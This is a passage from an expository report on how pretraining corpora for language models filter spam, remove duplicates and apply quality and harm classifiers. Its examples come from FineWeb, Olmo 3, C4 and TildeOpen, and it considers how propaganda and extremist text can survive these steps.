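All weights start at zero. During training, the program compares its estimate with the correct label and adjusts the weight of every sequence on the page:

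**change in weight = 0.002 × (label − estimated probability)**

The label is 1 for spam and 0 for other pages. If the filter gives a spam page a probability of 0.3, each sequence in that page gains 0.002 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.0014. The program goes through the training pages only once and uses no link information.

Cormack and colleagues trained three versions of the filter on different examples and averaged their scores to make a fourth. They tested all four on the pages the second group had labelled. The accuracy figure is the chance that the filter gives a random spam page a higher score than a random legitimate one.

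| Training examples | Human work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One page from each of about 8,200 British hosts, labelled for an older study | None beyond the existing labels | 0.94 |
| Results for 1,000 popular queries as spam, and 10,000 Open Directory pages as legitimate | None | 0.88 |
| The first group's 756 pages | 2 hours 20 minutes | 0.92 |
| Average of the three scores | As above | 0.95 |

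The researchers used popular queries as a honeypot, reasoning that spammers would target whatever most people searched for. They took the 1,000 most popular queries of 2008, starting with "britney spears", ran them on ClueWeb09 with a basic search method, and labelled the first ten results for each query as spam without reading them. Some of the labels must have been wrong, but the filter still learned to recognise spam. The British examples also worked well, although they came from a much smaller crawl made years earlier.

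Scoring the English pages took about 48 hours on one standard PC, or roughly 2,900 pages a second. The researchers then removed the pages with the highest spam scores from the results that TREC participants had already submitted. For systems that had searched all the English pages, removing the worst 70% of the collection worked best. The average share of relevant pages in the first ten results rose from 25% to 42%, and 36 of the 37 submissions improved. The other submission contained only Wikipedia articles, so it had no spam to remove.

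Filtering raised the score of the researchers' own simplest submission from 8%, the lowest of all, to 44%, which beat the best unfiltered submission's 41%. A system's original score hardly predicted its score after filtering, so spam had mattered more than the differences between search methods.

The researchers also tried moving suspicious pages down the results instead of deleting them. On average, the relevant share of the first 30 results rose from 26% to 39%. This improvement did not depend on tuning the filter to the test queries, because they set the size of the demotion for each query using only the other 49.

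### Near-duplicates in search collections

Search researchers also had to deal with copies that were not spam. *CopyCat* (2021) measured near-duplicates in two ClueWeb crawls and two Common Crawl snapshots. Between 14% and 52% of pages were near-duplicates within a crawl, but only about 0.7% to 2.5% were between crawls. The lower range probably reflects how much the web changes over several years, since the ClueWeb crawls date from 2009 and 2012. It doesn't apply to consecutive Common Crawl snapshots, which revisit many of the same addresses. Neither range distinguishes scraped reposts from pages that a single site publishes at more than one address.

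Near-duplicates can make a search system look better than it is. Assessors usually judge each page alone, so a system can get credit for showing the same article ten times. In *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection*, Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example from ClueWeb09, in which 40 of the 47 pages judged relevant to one query were near-duplicates of a single Wikipedia article. They also cite an earlier study of systems in a 2004 evaluation, which found that average scores fell by 20% when repeated results were counted as irrelevant.

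Copies also distort systems that learn to rank pages from examples. In *Sampling Bias Due to Near-Duplicates in Learning to Rank*, Fröbe, Bevendorff and colleagues (2020) found that duplicates in the training data cause overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. They also varied the number of Wikipedia near-duplicates in the training data and found that models could learn to rank such pages higher. Ranking models are very different from language models, but copying gives a text extra weight in the training of both.

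Whether software recognises two pages as copies depends partly on which text it compares. For the 2021 study, Fröbe and colleagues collected pairs of ClueWeb pages whose code listed the same original address. They compared each pair's full text, then the main text that four programs extracted. They checked 100 pairs for each method by hand. The table covers three of the methods and counts pairs as copies if their similarity was at least 0.9.

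| Text compared | Share of matches that were near-duplicates | Share of near-duplicates found |
|---|---|---|
| Full page | 98% | 26% |
| Main text from Trafilatura | 77% | 41% |
| Main text from Boilerpipe | 61% | 59% |

Removing menus and other surrounding text revealed more copies, but it also produced false matches, often because the program had extracted the wrong part of a page. FineWeb uses Trafilatura to extract text, so this kind of error could affect its deduplication too. The percentages would differ in an ordinary crawl, because the researchers chose pairs spread evenly across the range of similarity.

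### From search results to training data

A search engine only has to keep spam out of the results people see. It can leave a doubtful page in its index, rank it low, and still show it for a rare query that nothing else answers. Someone building a corpus has to keep or drop each page, and any spam page they keep can become training text, even if no search would show it.

Even a small error rate can therefore leave many spam pages in a large corpus. If the combined classifier of Ntoulas and colleagues had filtered their sample, 327 of the 14,932 remaining pages, or 2.2%, would have been spam. At the same rate, a corpus of 10 billion pages would contain about 220 million spam pages.

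Link rankings are least informative about the sites where fringe text is likely to appear. TrustRank, for example, gives no score to a site without incoming links, whether the site hosts a gardening diary or a neo-Nazi essay. Cui and colleagues did not try to separate spam from obscure but legitimate sites, because a crawler can visit both at a low default rate, but a corpus builder would need to separate them.

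Spam detectors also look for signs of deception or junk, not extreme views. A fluent extremist essay on an ordinary blog has a normal compression ratio, normal phrases and no stuffed keywords, so a content filter would probably pass it. The honeypot method would not help much either. Spammers target popular searches, but there is no similar list of queries known to return almost only extremist text.

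A spam filter might catch a content farm's copy of a harmless recipe, depending on what the filter examines. Cormack and colleagues built a filter that reads a page's HTML, so it could learn to recognise a farm's template or advertising code. A filter that reads only the extracted article would score the copy and the original alike.

Because of this difference, a filter based on links or page code could remove 300 farm copies of an article and keep the original on a reputable site. This would reduce the extra weight farms give a text, whatever its politics.

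The older content methods are also likely to miss much of today's spam, since they looked for clumsy repetition and random words. Even purpose-built detectors, such as the one He, Govindan and colleagues used, struggle with text from recent language models. Search engines do not reliably demote republished text either. For example, the Big News Network has ranked high in searches about Xinjiang.

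## How deduplication works and which copies it misses

Text filters treat nearly identical pages alike, so corpus builders need separate software that compares documents with one another and removes the extra copies. The three main methods find identical documents, identical passages and similar documents. All three miss some copies, and some builders deliberately keep or restore others.

### Identical documents

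Deduplication software uses a hash function to give every document a short fingerprint, as Elazar and colleagues did to count exact copies. It keeps one document per fingerprint, so it never has to compare two documents directly.

For *Olmo 3*, this step alone cut the number of filtered web pages by 67%, from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. The data came from 104 snapshots, so many of the removed documents were probably repeated captures of unchanged pages. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, puts the reduction at about 17% for data that included 99 snapshots. Its deduplication was local, so it probably missed copies stored in different parts of the corpus.

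Exact hashing fails as soon as a copier changes anything. A new headline, date or menu entry gives the page a different fingerprint.

### Identical passages

A second method finds long passages that occur more than once, even when the surrounding text differs. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every ending of a text. The endings of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts endings that begin alike next to each other. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word.

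To search a corpus, the software joins all the documents into one string, sorts its suffixes (the text from each point to the end) and compares each with the next. If two neighbours share their first 50 tokens, the corpus contains that passage at least twice. Ordinary prose often repeats sequences of fewer than ten tokens, so Lee and colleagues needed a longer threshold. They found no false matches among the 25-token sequences they inspected, then doubled that length to 50 to be safe. For C4, the sorted list took up 1.5 terabytes, and a single large machine built it in under 12 hours.

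This method finds a copied article whatever page template surrounds it, as long as at least 50 consecutive tokens are unchanged. It may also delete a text's credit line and leave its claims because, as Lee and colleagues warn, credit lines often recur across documents.

### Similar documents

MinHash, the method that FineWeb uses to find near-duplicates, works in four steps:

1. The software splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences. "The cat sat on the mat" contains two, "the cat sat on the" and "cat sat on the mat".
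2. A hash function gives each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The software keeps only the smallest number in each document.
3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.
4. It divides the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers. Two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket.

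The sequence with the smallest number is in effect a random choice from all the sequences in the two documents. The documents have the same smallest number only if both contain that sequence. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences across both documents, which is their Jaccard similarity, s.

The chance that all 8 numbers in a bucket agree is s⁸, so the chance that a bucket fails to match is 1 − s⁸. All 14 buckets fail with a chance of (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This leaves:

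**chance that two documents match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴**

| Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 99% |

Penedo and colleagues chose these settings to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. The cut-off is gradual, so the software misses almost a quarter of pairs that are exactly 75% similar.

### The effect of page templates

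Suppose two sites carry the same article of 600 five-word sequences, and each surrounds it with its own menus, links and notices. If text extraction leaves 50 sequences of this surrounding text on each page, the pages share 600 of 700 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.86.

The table compares FineWeb's setting with the one Lee and colleagues used, which needs more computation because it has 9,000 hashes in 450 buckets of 20. The formula for the second setting is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

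| Template sequences on each page | Similarity | Chance of a match, FineWeb's setting | Chance of a match, 9,000 hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 ÷ 700 = 0.86 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 150 | 600 ÷ 900 = 0.67 | 43% | 13% |
| 300 | 600 ÷ 1,200 = 0.5 | 5% | Less than 0.1% |

The extra hashes make the cut-off sharper, so deduplication catches more pairs just above it but fewer below it. A builder who wants to catch reposts surrounded by a lot of template text would do better with FineWeb's setting, which uses fewer hashes, or with a search for repeated passages.

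Sites in one republishing network often share a template, which makes their copies of an article easier to match than copies on unrelated sites. A shared template can also make different articles look like duplicates. If two pages share 600 sequences from the template and each has 100 of its own, their similarity is 0.75, so FineWeb's software would probably delete one of the two articles.

Deduplication can also miss a short text copied into a long page, such as a one-page manifesto in a forum thread. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, gives a rare estimate of such partial copying. In a separate test of 2,944 documents sampled after MinHash had removed the near-duplicates, about 6% still had at least half of their text elsewhere in the corpus. The rate for web pages could be quite different.

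### Chains of matches

When a text has more than two copies, the software has more chances to detect each one. FineWeb links matches in chains, so if A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other.

Suppose that 300 sites carry the article, each with 150 template sequences of its own. Any two pages have only a 43% chance of matching, but a page needs to match just one of the other 299 to join a cluster. These matches are not independent, because all the pages contain the same article. A page can join a cluster if all 8 smallest numbers in at least one bucket come from the article. With this many copies, another page will almost certainly have the same 8 numbers.

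The article supplies 600 of the page's 750 sequences, or 80%. The chance that the page joins a cluster is therefore about 1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)¹⁴, or 92%, and about 23 of the 300 copies would escape on average. With 300 template sequences per page, the article's share falls to two thirds and the chance to 43%, so about 170 copies would escape. Chains help a great deal in both cases, but they can't fully offset a very heavy template.

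Chains can also join unrelated documents A and B, because each may resemble C for a different reason. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes a check of about 10,000 supposed duplicate pairs in a collection of web documents. Chaining had produced four false clusters of about 50 to 60 documents each.

Some builders therefore check each pair before they accept it as a duplicate. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses FineWeb's 14 buckets of 8 but requires an estimated similarity of at least 0.8, and Lee and colleagues set a similar minimum. If similarity is measured on five-word sequences, the 0.8 minimum would reject every pair in the example that has 150 or more template sequences. The check protects different articles from deletion but misses more reposts.

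### Rewrites and translations

Changing a few words can greatly reduce the similarity between two copies, because each changed word alters five overlapping five-word sequences. If software replaces one word in ten at random, a five-word sequence has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of staying intact. The rewrite and the original then have a similarity of 0.59 ÷ (2 − 0.59), or about 0.42.

| Share of words replaced | Similarity to the original | Chance of a match, FineWeb's setting |
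|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.42 | 1% |

MinHash would therefore probably have failed to match the originals with the rewrites from the synonym-swapping network that turned "classified materials" into "delicate supplies". It could still have matched copies of the same rewrite on different sites in the network. If a language model writes a new version for every site, there may be no two copies similar enough to match.

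Translations escape as well, and FineWeb2's software never even compares them with the original, because it deduplicates each language separately.

Researchers have proposed comparing documents by meaning, using numerical representations from a language model, but FineWeb and Olmo 3 match words. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even heavily deduplicated corpora keep paraphrased templates and pages that restate the same information.

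### The first large test

Lee and colleagues were the first to show in detail how deduplication affects language models. They searched four datasets for near-duplicates and for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles from Common Crawl | 13.63% | 19.4% |
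| LM1B | Single sentences from the news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia articles | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The builders of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove copies. For RealNews, they hashed the first 100 characters of each article, which can miss copies that open differently. Lee and colleagues found two news items in LM1B that were identical except that one began with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)".

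Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4 were pairs, but 280 contained more than 5,000 pages and the largest had 250,933. One 61-word sentence of clumsy ad copy about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times, and a notice from wallpaper download sites appeared 40,340 times.

In C4, the sites with the highest share of duplicates mostly sold many similar products. In RealNews, content aggregators were especially common among these sites, but the list also includes addresses such as amp.nymag.com and dev.screenrant.com, which look like alternative versions of a publisher's own site. The RealNews figure therefore mixes scraped reposts with pages that publishers duplicated themselves.

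Lee and colleagues then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured how much of the output was part of 50-token passages copied from the training data.

| Training data | Copied output after one pass | Copied output after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
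| C4 without near-duplicates | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| C4 without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The well-known tenfold fall in memorized output was measured after one pass through the training data. After two passes, the fall was about sixfold for the model trained without near-duplicates and ninefold for the one trained without repeated passages.

Tests with prompts link memorization to duplication more directly. Lee and colleagues gave the original model the first 32 tokens of training documents. When the document had duplicates, 36% of the model's output was copied text, compared with 0.4% when it had none. Removing near-duplicates from the training data cut the first figure to 3% and left the second unchanged, so it reduced memorization only for documents that had duplicates.

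Training on the smaller datasets did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and sometimes made them better. Lee and colleagues saw no disadvantage to deduplication, although they had not looked for harms such as lost facts. They also did not study what kinds of text the models had memorized, beyond noting that much of it was harmless and that most examples seemed to be advertisements. Their experiment shows that models recite a text more readily when the training data contains copies of it, but they did not test fringe text separately.

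### When removing more copies did not help

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) supported strict deduplication in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They applied it to four existing corpora, and models trained on the deduplicated versions scored 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points higher on a set of language tasks.

FineWeb first deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, on the assumption that more deduplication would produce better models. The process started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing any page that matched one already kept. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. But a test model trained on a sample of the remaining text scored hardly better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

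To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens, a tenth or less of the total, and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which reduced it to 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on it and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

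A likely reason is that useful pages tend to stay online and attract copies. The software deleted the 2013 versions of these pages because they matched later captures or copies. The 2013 pages that remained resembled nothing in the later snapshots, and many were junk. The useful pages were still in the corpus as newer versions, but they had lost the extra weight from repetition.

Deduplication can also raise fringe text's share of a corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 100 ordinary articles that appear nine times each and 100 pages of junk or extremist text that appear once each. The junk and extremist pages make up 10% of the documents before deduplication and 50% afterwards. If developers train a model on the same number of tokens either way, those pages will appear more often in training, even though nobody has copied them.

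Deduplication therefore reduces a fringe text's share of the corpus if the text has more copies than average, and increases that share if the text has fewer. Without copy counts for extremist text, nobody can tell which usually happens.

Penedo and colleagues hypothesize that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. This would fit both their results and those for RefinedWeb.

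The tests by Penedo and colleagues may also have understated the harm from leftover copies, because each model trained on at most 350 billion tokens, a small sample that seldom includes multiple copies of the same document. To illustrate the problem, they simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, whereas training on the full corpus would include all 100 copies.

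### What remains when builders treat snapshots separately

Because FineWeb's final version treats each snapshot separately, a page that the crawler captures unchanged in 20 snapshots can reach the corpus 20 times.

Repeated captures make up much of FineWeb. After deduplicating each crawl separately, Penedo and colleagues tried keeping only one document per web address, which removed 71.5% of the remaining tokens. Similarly, about half of the state media articles were repeated captures. Penedo and colleagues decided against keeping one document per address because models trained on the smaller dataset did worse.

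Under this system, a text's time online can matter as much as the number of sites that carry it. An article on one stable page might appear in 20 of the 96 snapshots. If 300 sites carry it and the software matches all the copies in each snapshot, it can appear at most 96 times. That is less than five times the weight of the single page, and the increase comes mainly from the crawler being more likely to find at least one copy each time.

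The advantage of copying is much larger when copies escape deduplication. If each page had 150 template sequences and the crawler captured all 300 copies in a snapshot, about 23 unmatched copies and one from the cluster would survive. Over 20 such snapshots, about 480 documents would survive.

FineWeb keeps one random copy from each cluster of duplicates, so when an original has 299 reposts, the copy it keeps will almost always be a repost, which may not credit the original. Anyone who searches the corpus by the original publisher's web address could then wrongly conclude that the text is absent.

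### How newer pipelines treat copies

Builders often divide large corpora into shards because they can rarely compare all the documents at once. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that copies in different shards are never compared. Penedo and colleagues split RefinedWeb into 100 shards. If 300 copies of an article fall into these at random, about 95 shards will contain at least one, so even perfect matching within each shard would leave about 95 copies. They also removed web addresses that they had already kept in another shard, but this doesn't catch the same article at a different address. Deduplication within shards removes a much larger share of the largest clusters, since it would cut 250,000 copies to 100.

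*Olmo 3* describes three stages of deduplication, which together reduced the number of web documents by 75%.

| Stage | Where the software looked for copies | Amount removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical documents | Whole corpus | 67% of documents | 12.8 billion |
| Similar documents | 32 shards | 23% of documents | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages of at least 500 bytes | 57 shards | 14% of text | 9.7 billion |

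The third stage can catch an article that the second missed because of its template. If the shards are random and the second stage matches perfectly, the 300 copies would fall to about 32 after the second stage and about 25 after the third. The third stage always leaves at least one occurrence of a passage, which earlier suffix-array methods did not guarantee, according to *Olmo 3*. The pipeline keeps the most recently crawled document from each cluster of similar ones, so a late repost can replace an older original.

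The Olmo team then added repetition back according to quality scores. In an example from the report, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A fringe article therefore gains little from being copied, but it could appear up to seven times if it scores well.

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) deduplicated all the snapshots of each language together but recorded how many documents each cluster had contained. They call repeating selected documents afterward "rehydration", and it lets developers restore some of the copies.

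The number of times a document was repeated depended on how often the quality filters rejected documents from clusters of the same size. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate got a weight of 10, so each document from those clusters appeared ten times. Sizes with a rejection rate above the overall average got a weight of 1, and the rest got weights in between. Models trained on the rehydrated data generally did better than models trained on the deduplicated data alone.

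An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues (2024) used fixed weights, from 3 for documents with a few duplicates to 10 for those with more than 1,000. An article with 300 copies would get a weight of 8. Copying would still increase an article's weight under that scheme, though far less than without deduplication.

Other recent pipelines handle duplicates differently. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, describes weights that grow with cluster size but are capped for very large clusters, which often consist of spam or boilerplate. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps several variants from each cluster and treats the number of copies as one quality signal among many. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares documents across all sources and keeps the copy from the preferred source or with the better quality score.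 That rule could favour a reputable original over a content farm's copy, if the builder has ranked the two sites correctly.

| Pipeline | Which copy it keeps | What happens to the copy count |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | A random one in each snapshot | Copies in other snapshots remain |
| FineWeb2 | One per language | Developers can repeat documents up to ten times, depending on cluster size |
| Olmo 3 | The most recent | The pipeline discards it and repeats pages by quality score |
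| *Fine PT-PT Web* | One in each collection | Larger clusters get more weight, up to a cap |
| *xGen-small Technical Report* | Several variants | It becomes one quality signal among many |

### Whether many copies indicate quality or spam

Evidence from FineWeb2 suggests that very low and very high copy counts are both signs of low quality. In French, the filters rejected a larger share of documents that had no duplicates, and of those in the largest clusters, than of documents in between. Penedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of the languages they checked, although the best cluster size varied with the size of the corpus.

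This helps reconcile the other findings. The wedding sentence and the wallpaper notice in C4 are among the most heavily copied text, where copies come from templates and spam. The junk in FineWeb's 2013 snapshot had few or no later copies. Between these extremes, repetition can mean people found a page worth keeping online or republishing. *Olmo 3* accordingly treats a high copy count as a weak sign of quality, but its pipeline discards the count because repeating a document more than a few times has rapidly diminishing returns.

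*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) argues that training on a good document many times is probably still better than training on a poor one for the first time. That makes the choice of documents more important than the number of copies on the web.

"Quality" in these studies means that a page passes filters or improves a model's test scores, neither of which measures whether the page is true. An RT article that 50 aggregators have copied could have the same cluster size as an accurate agency report, and it could get the same filter results because it is fluent and well formatted. A developer who repeats documents from medium-sized clusters would then give both the same extra weight.

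A cluster's size also combines repeated captures of the same page with copies on other sites. In FineWeb2, a cluster of 50 could be one respected page captured in 50 snapshots, or a propaganda article posted on 50 sites and captured once on each. Counting the site owners in each cluster would show whether a single publisher or republishing network produced most of the copies.

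## What quality and harm filters remove and leave in

Deduplication can cut 300 copies of an article to one, but other filters determine whether that copy reaches the corpus. Pipelines usually check a page's URL and wording first, which takes little compute, then use classifiers to judge the page's quality and sometimes its harmfulness.

The table compares the filters on three invented pages. The first is a content farm page stuffed with search terms. The second is a clean repost of an RT article on an aggregator's site, with no credit to RT. The third is a fluent extremist essay on a small personal site, whose author avoids slurs. The outcomes are inferred from how the filters work, not from tests.

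| Filter | Farm page | Propaganda repost | Extremist essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | Fails if the list includes the domain | Passes, unless the list includes the aggregator | Probably passes |
| Word list | Passes, unless it advertises pornography | Passes | Passes |
| Rules on repetition and punctuation | Probably fails | Passes | Passes |
| Quality classifier | Low score | Middling score | Possibly a high score |
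| Harm classifier | Passes | Passes | Uncertain |

### Domain blocklists

A domain blocklist filters pages by address alone, dropping any page whose domain is on a list or whose address contains a banned word. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) cites one list of 4.6 million addresses for spam and adult content and another of 13 million unsafe domains.

Even long blocklists remove few pages. For *Olmo 3*, address filters removed only 0.9% of the documents. A content farm can escape a blocklist by moving to a new domain. Blocking extremist sites one at a time would also achieve little, because the extremist documents Nikolaev and Mattheis found in Dolma were scattered over many domains.

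### Word lists

A word list, such as C4's list of obscene terms, filters pages by the words in their text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied C4's list and one from Hatebase, a collection of hate speech terms, to sentences from Common Crawl. C4's list most often matched sexual words such as "porn" and "nude", while the Hatebase list's most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks", "married to" and "of white".

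The second list could flag a history of slavery or a wedding announcement but miss an essay that argues politely for expelling a minority. An RT article reads like ordinary news, so a repost of one should pass both lists.

### Rules on length, repetition and punctuation

The next filters measure features of the text regardless of its meaning. They did most of the filtering for *Olmo 3*. Each figure in the table is a share of the original documents.

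| Step | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Banned addresses | 0.9% |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% |
| Too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% |
| Boilerplate lines and lines full of numbers | 2.8% |
| Not in English | 2.4% |
| Too many questionable sentences | 3.7% |

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, give exact limits for a model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages. Their software drops a page if any of these is true:

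- It has fewer than 50 words.
- Punctuation marks make up less than 1.2% or more than 8% of its characters.
- Capital letters make up more than 23% of its characters.
- Very common words, such as "the" in English, make up less than 8% of its words.

The farm page would probably fail the filter because a string of search terms contains few common words and little punctuation. The repost and the essay would pass, but an extremist rant typed in capitals would not.

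### How Olmo 3 scores and samples pages

The Olmo team trained the quality classifier for *Olmo 3* with good examples from four collections of questions, instructions and answers. One of them, ELI5, comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Another, WildChat, contains real conversations with ChatGPT. The team used 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text as negative examples.

The classifier uses fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, averages these lists over the page and calculates a score from the average. The score measures how much a page resembles a helpful answer. A keyword list should score badly. A reposted news article might score in the middle, because it probably resembles a helpful answer less than an explanation does. An essay that patiently explains falling wages by blaming an ethnic group could score well.

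A second classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics, including politics. The pipeline then ranks pages by quality within each topic. The extremist essay therefore competes with other political pages, such as campaign leaflets and angry comment threads, and not with science articles. Within each topic, this formula sets how often training uses each page above the discarded bottom 40%:

**times sampled = C × (x − 0.4)ᵖ × e^(λ(x − 0.4))**

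Here x is the page's rank within its topic, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The software sets C, p and λ so that the topic supplies its planned number of tokens and each top page appears at most seven times.

The Olmo team planned each topic's share by training many small models on different mixes, then choosing the mix they predicted would do best on tests of maths, code and question answering. That mix greatly increases the share of science and software pages, so other topics, probably including politics, lose share overall.

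The final mix has 4.51 trillion web tokens from a pool of 8.14 trillion, so the average rate is 0.55. The table shows results for this rate and two invented ones, assuming p is 1 and λ is 0, which makes the curve a straight line.

| Average rate for the topic | Lowest 40% of pages | Page at the 70th percentile | Top 5% of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 times | 0.8 times |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.9 times | 1.8 times |
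| 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 times | 4.8 times |

Steeper curves favour the top pages even more. This sampling would probably reduce the total amount of fringe text by removing crude pages and including more science and software. A fringe page near the top of its topic could still be sampled more often. Researchers could check this by finding which quality groups contain known fringe texts, because Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the pool's web pages in folders named by topic and quality group.

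### Harm classifiers

A harm classifier estimates the probability that a page or sentence is harmful, and the builder removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Many classifiers were trained on online comments that people had labelled as insulting or hateful, so they mainly detect abusive language, which the farm page and the repost don't contain. The essay might also get a low score, since even HarmFormer, the filter from Mendu and colleagues, missed more than half of such pages.

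Some pipelines omit toxicity filtering. Dolma's pipeline included a toxicity filter, but *Olmo 3* does not list one among its steps for web pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves the detection of individual harms to future work.

### What seven filters removed from the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied which people disappear from a corpus when filters remove harmful text. They first surveyed 55 papers, mostly technical reports on language models, and found that recent ones explain less about filtering than earlier ones. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that mentioned no harm filters.

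They then drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Software found people's names in the pages and looked them up in a Wikidata-based database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. The term "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. On average, each sample mentioned people in the database 128,025 times.

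The table shows the share of each group's mentions that the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (harm classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText (harm classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
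| profanity-check (harm classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as the good example | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as the good example | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters worsen the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination, but their evidence mainly concerns women. Four of the five harm filters did not consistently remove more mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people, and Perspective API affected all four groups almost equally.

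The effect on the corpus was also small. C4's word list lowered women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, as calculated from these figures. The OpenWebText classifier raised it to 24.7% because it removed more mentions of men. However, the benchmark applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's filter drops the whole page and could remove many more mentions.

The occupations of the people removed help explain the gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women removed, but it was not among the top five for Western women before filtering. Part of the loss comes from removing sexual text, which a dataset builder may have intended. The benchmark counts only named people, so it would miss the removal of a page about Muslims or gay people in general. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite the 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which linked filtering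 to a loss of terms for vulnerable groups.

The harm classifiers also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged.

Quality filters were a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the harm filters had flagged, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 93.5%. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both classifiers kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, and the OpenWebText classifier increased their share of the text by about a quarter.

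Other quality filters may do better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that filtering for educational content correlates with lower toxicity. The benchmark's two classifiers imitate the filters of older models such as GPT-3, so its results may not apply to the classifier in *Olmo 3*.

### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

Most filters don't target propaganda, but Bergmanis and colleagues tried to remove it from TildeOpen's training data. They first used lists of banned domains in every language, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network, and sites restricted by national regulators such as Latvia's media council.

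The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western articles, so the researchers added a topic filter for Russian only. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, to divide the Russian documents into 200 clusters. They then removed every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which amounted to about 5% of the Russian documents.

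The topic filter could catch a Russian-language repost on an unlisted site, which a domain list would miss. It would not catch an English translation of the same article, so an English repost on an unlisted aggregator would pass both filters.

Bergmanis and colleagues say they know of no earlier model with such a filter. They justify theirs by the scale of Russian state manipulation of the web. They cite reports that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data, and an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of answers. The audit offers only limited support for filtering, because chatbots can also find such claims through retrieval, which a cleaner training corpus would not prevent.

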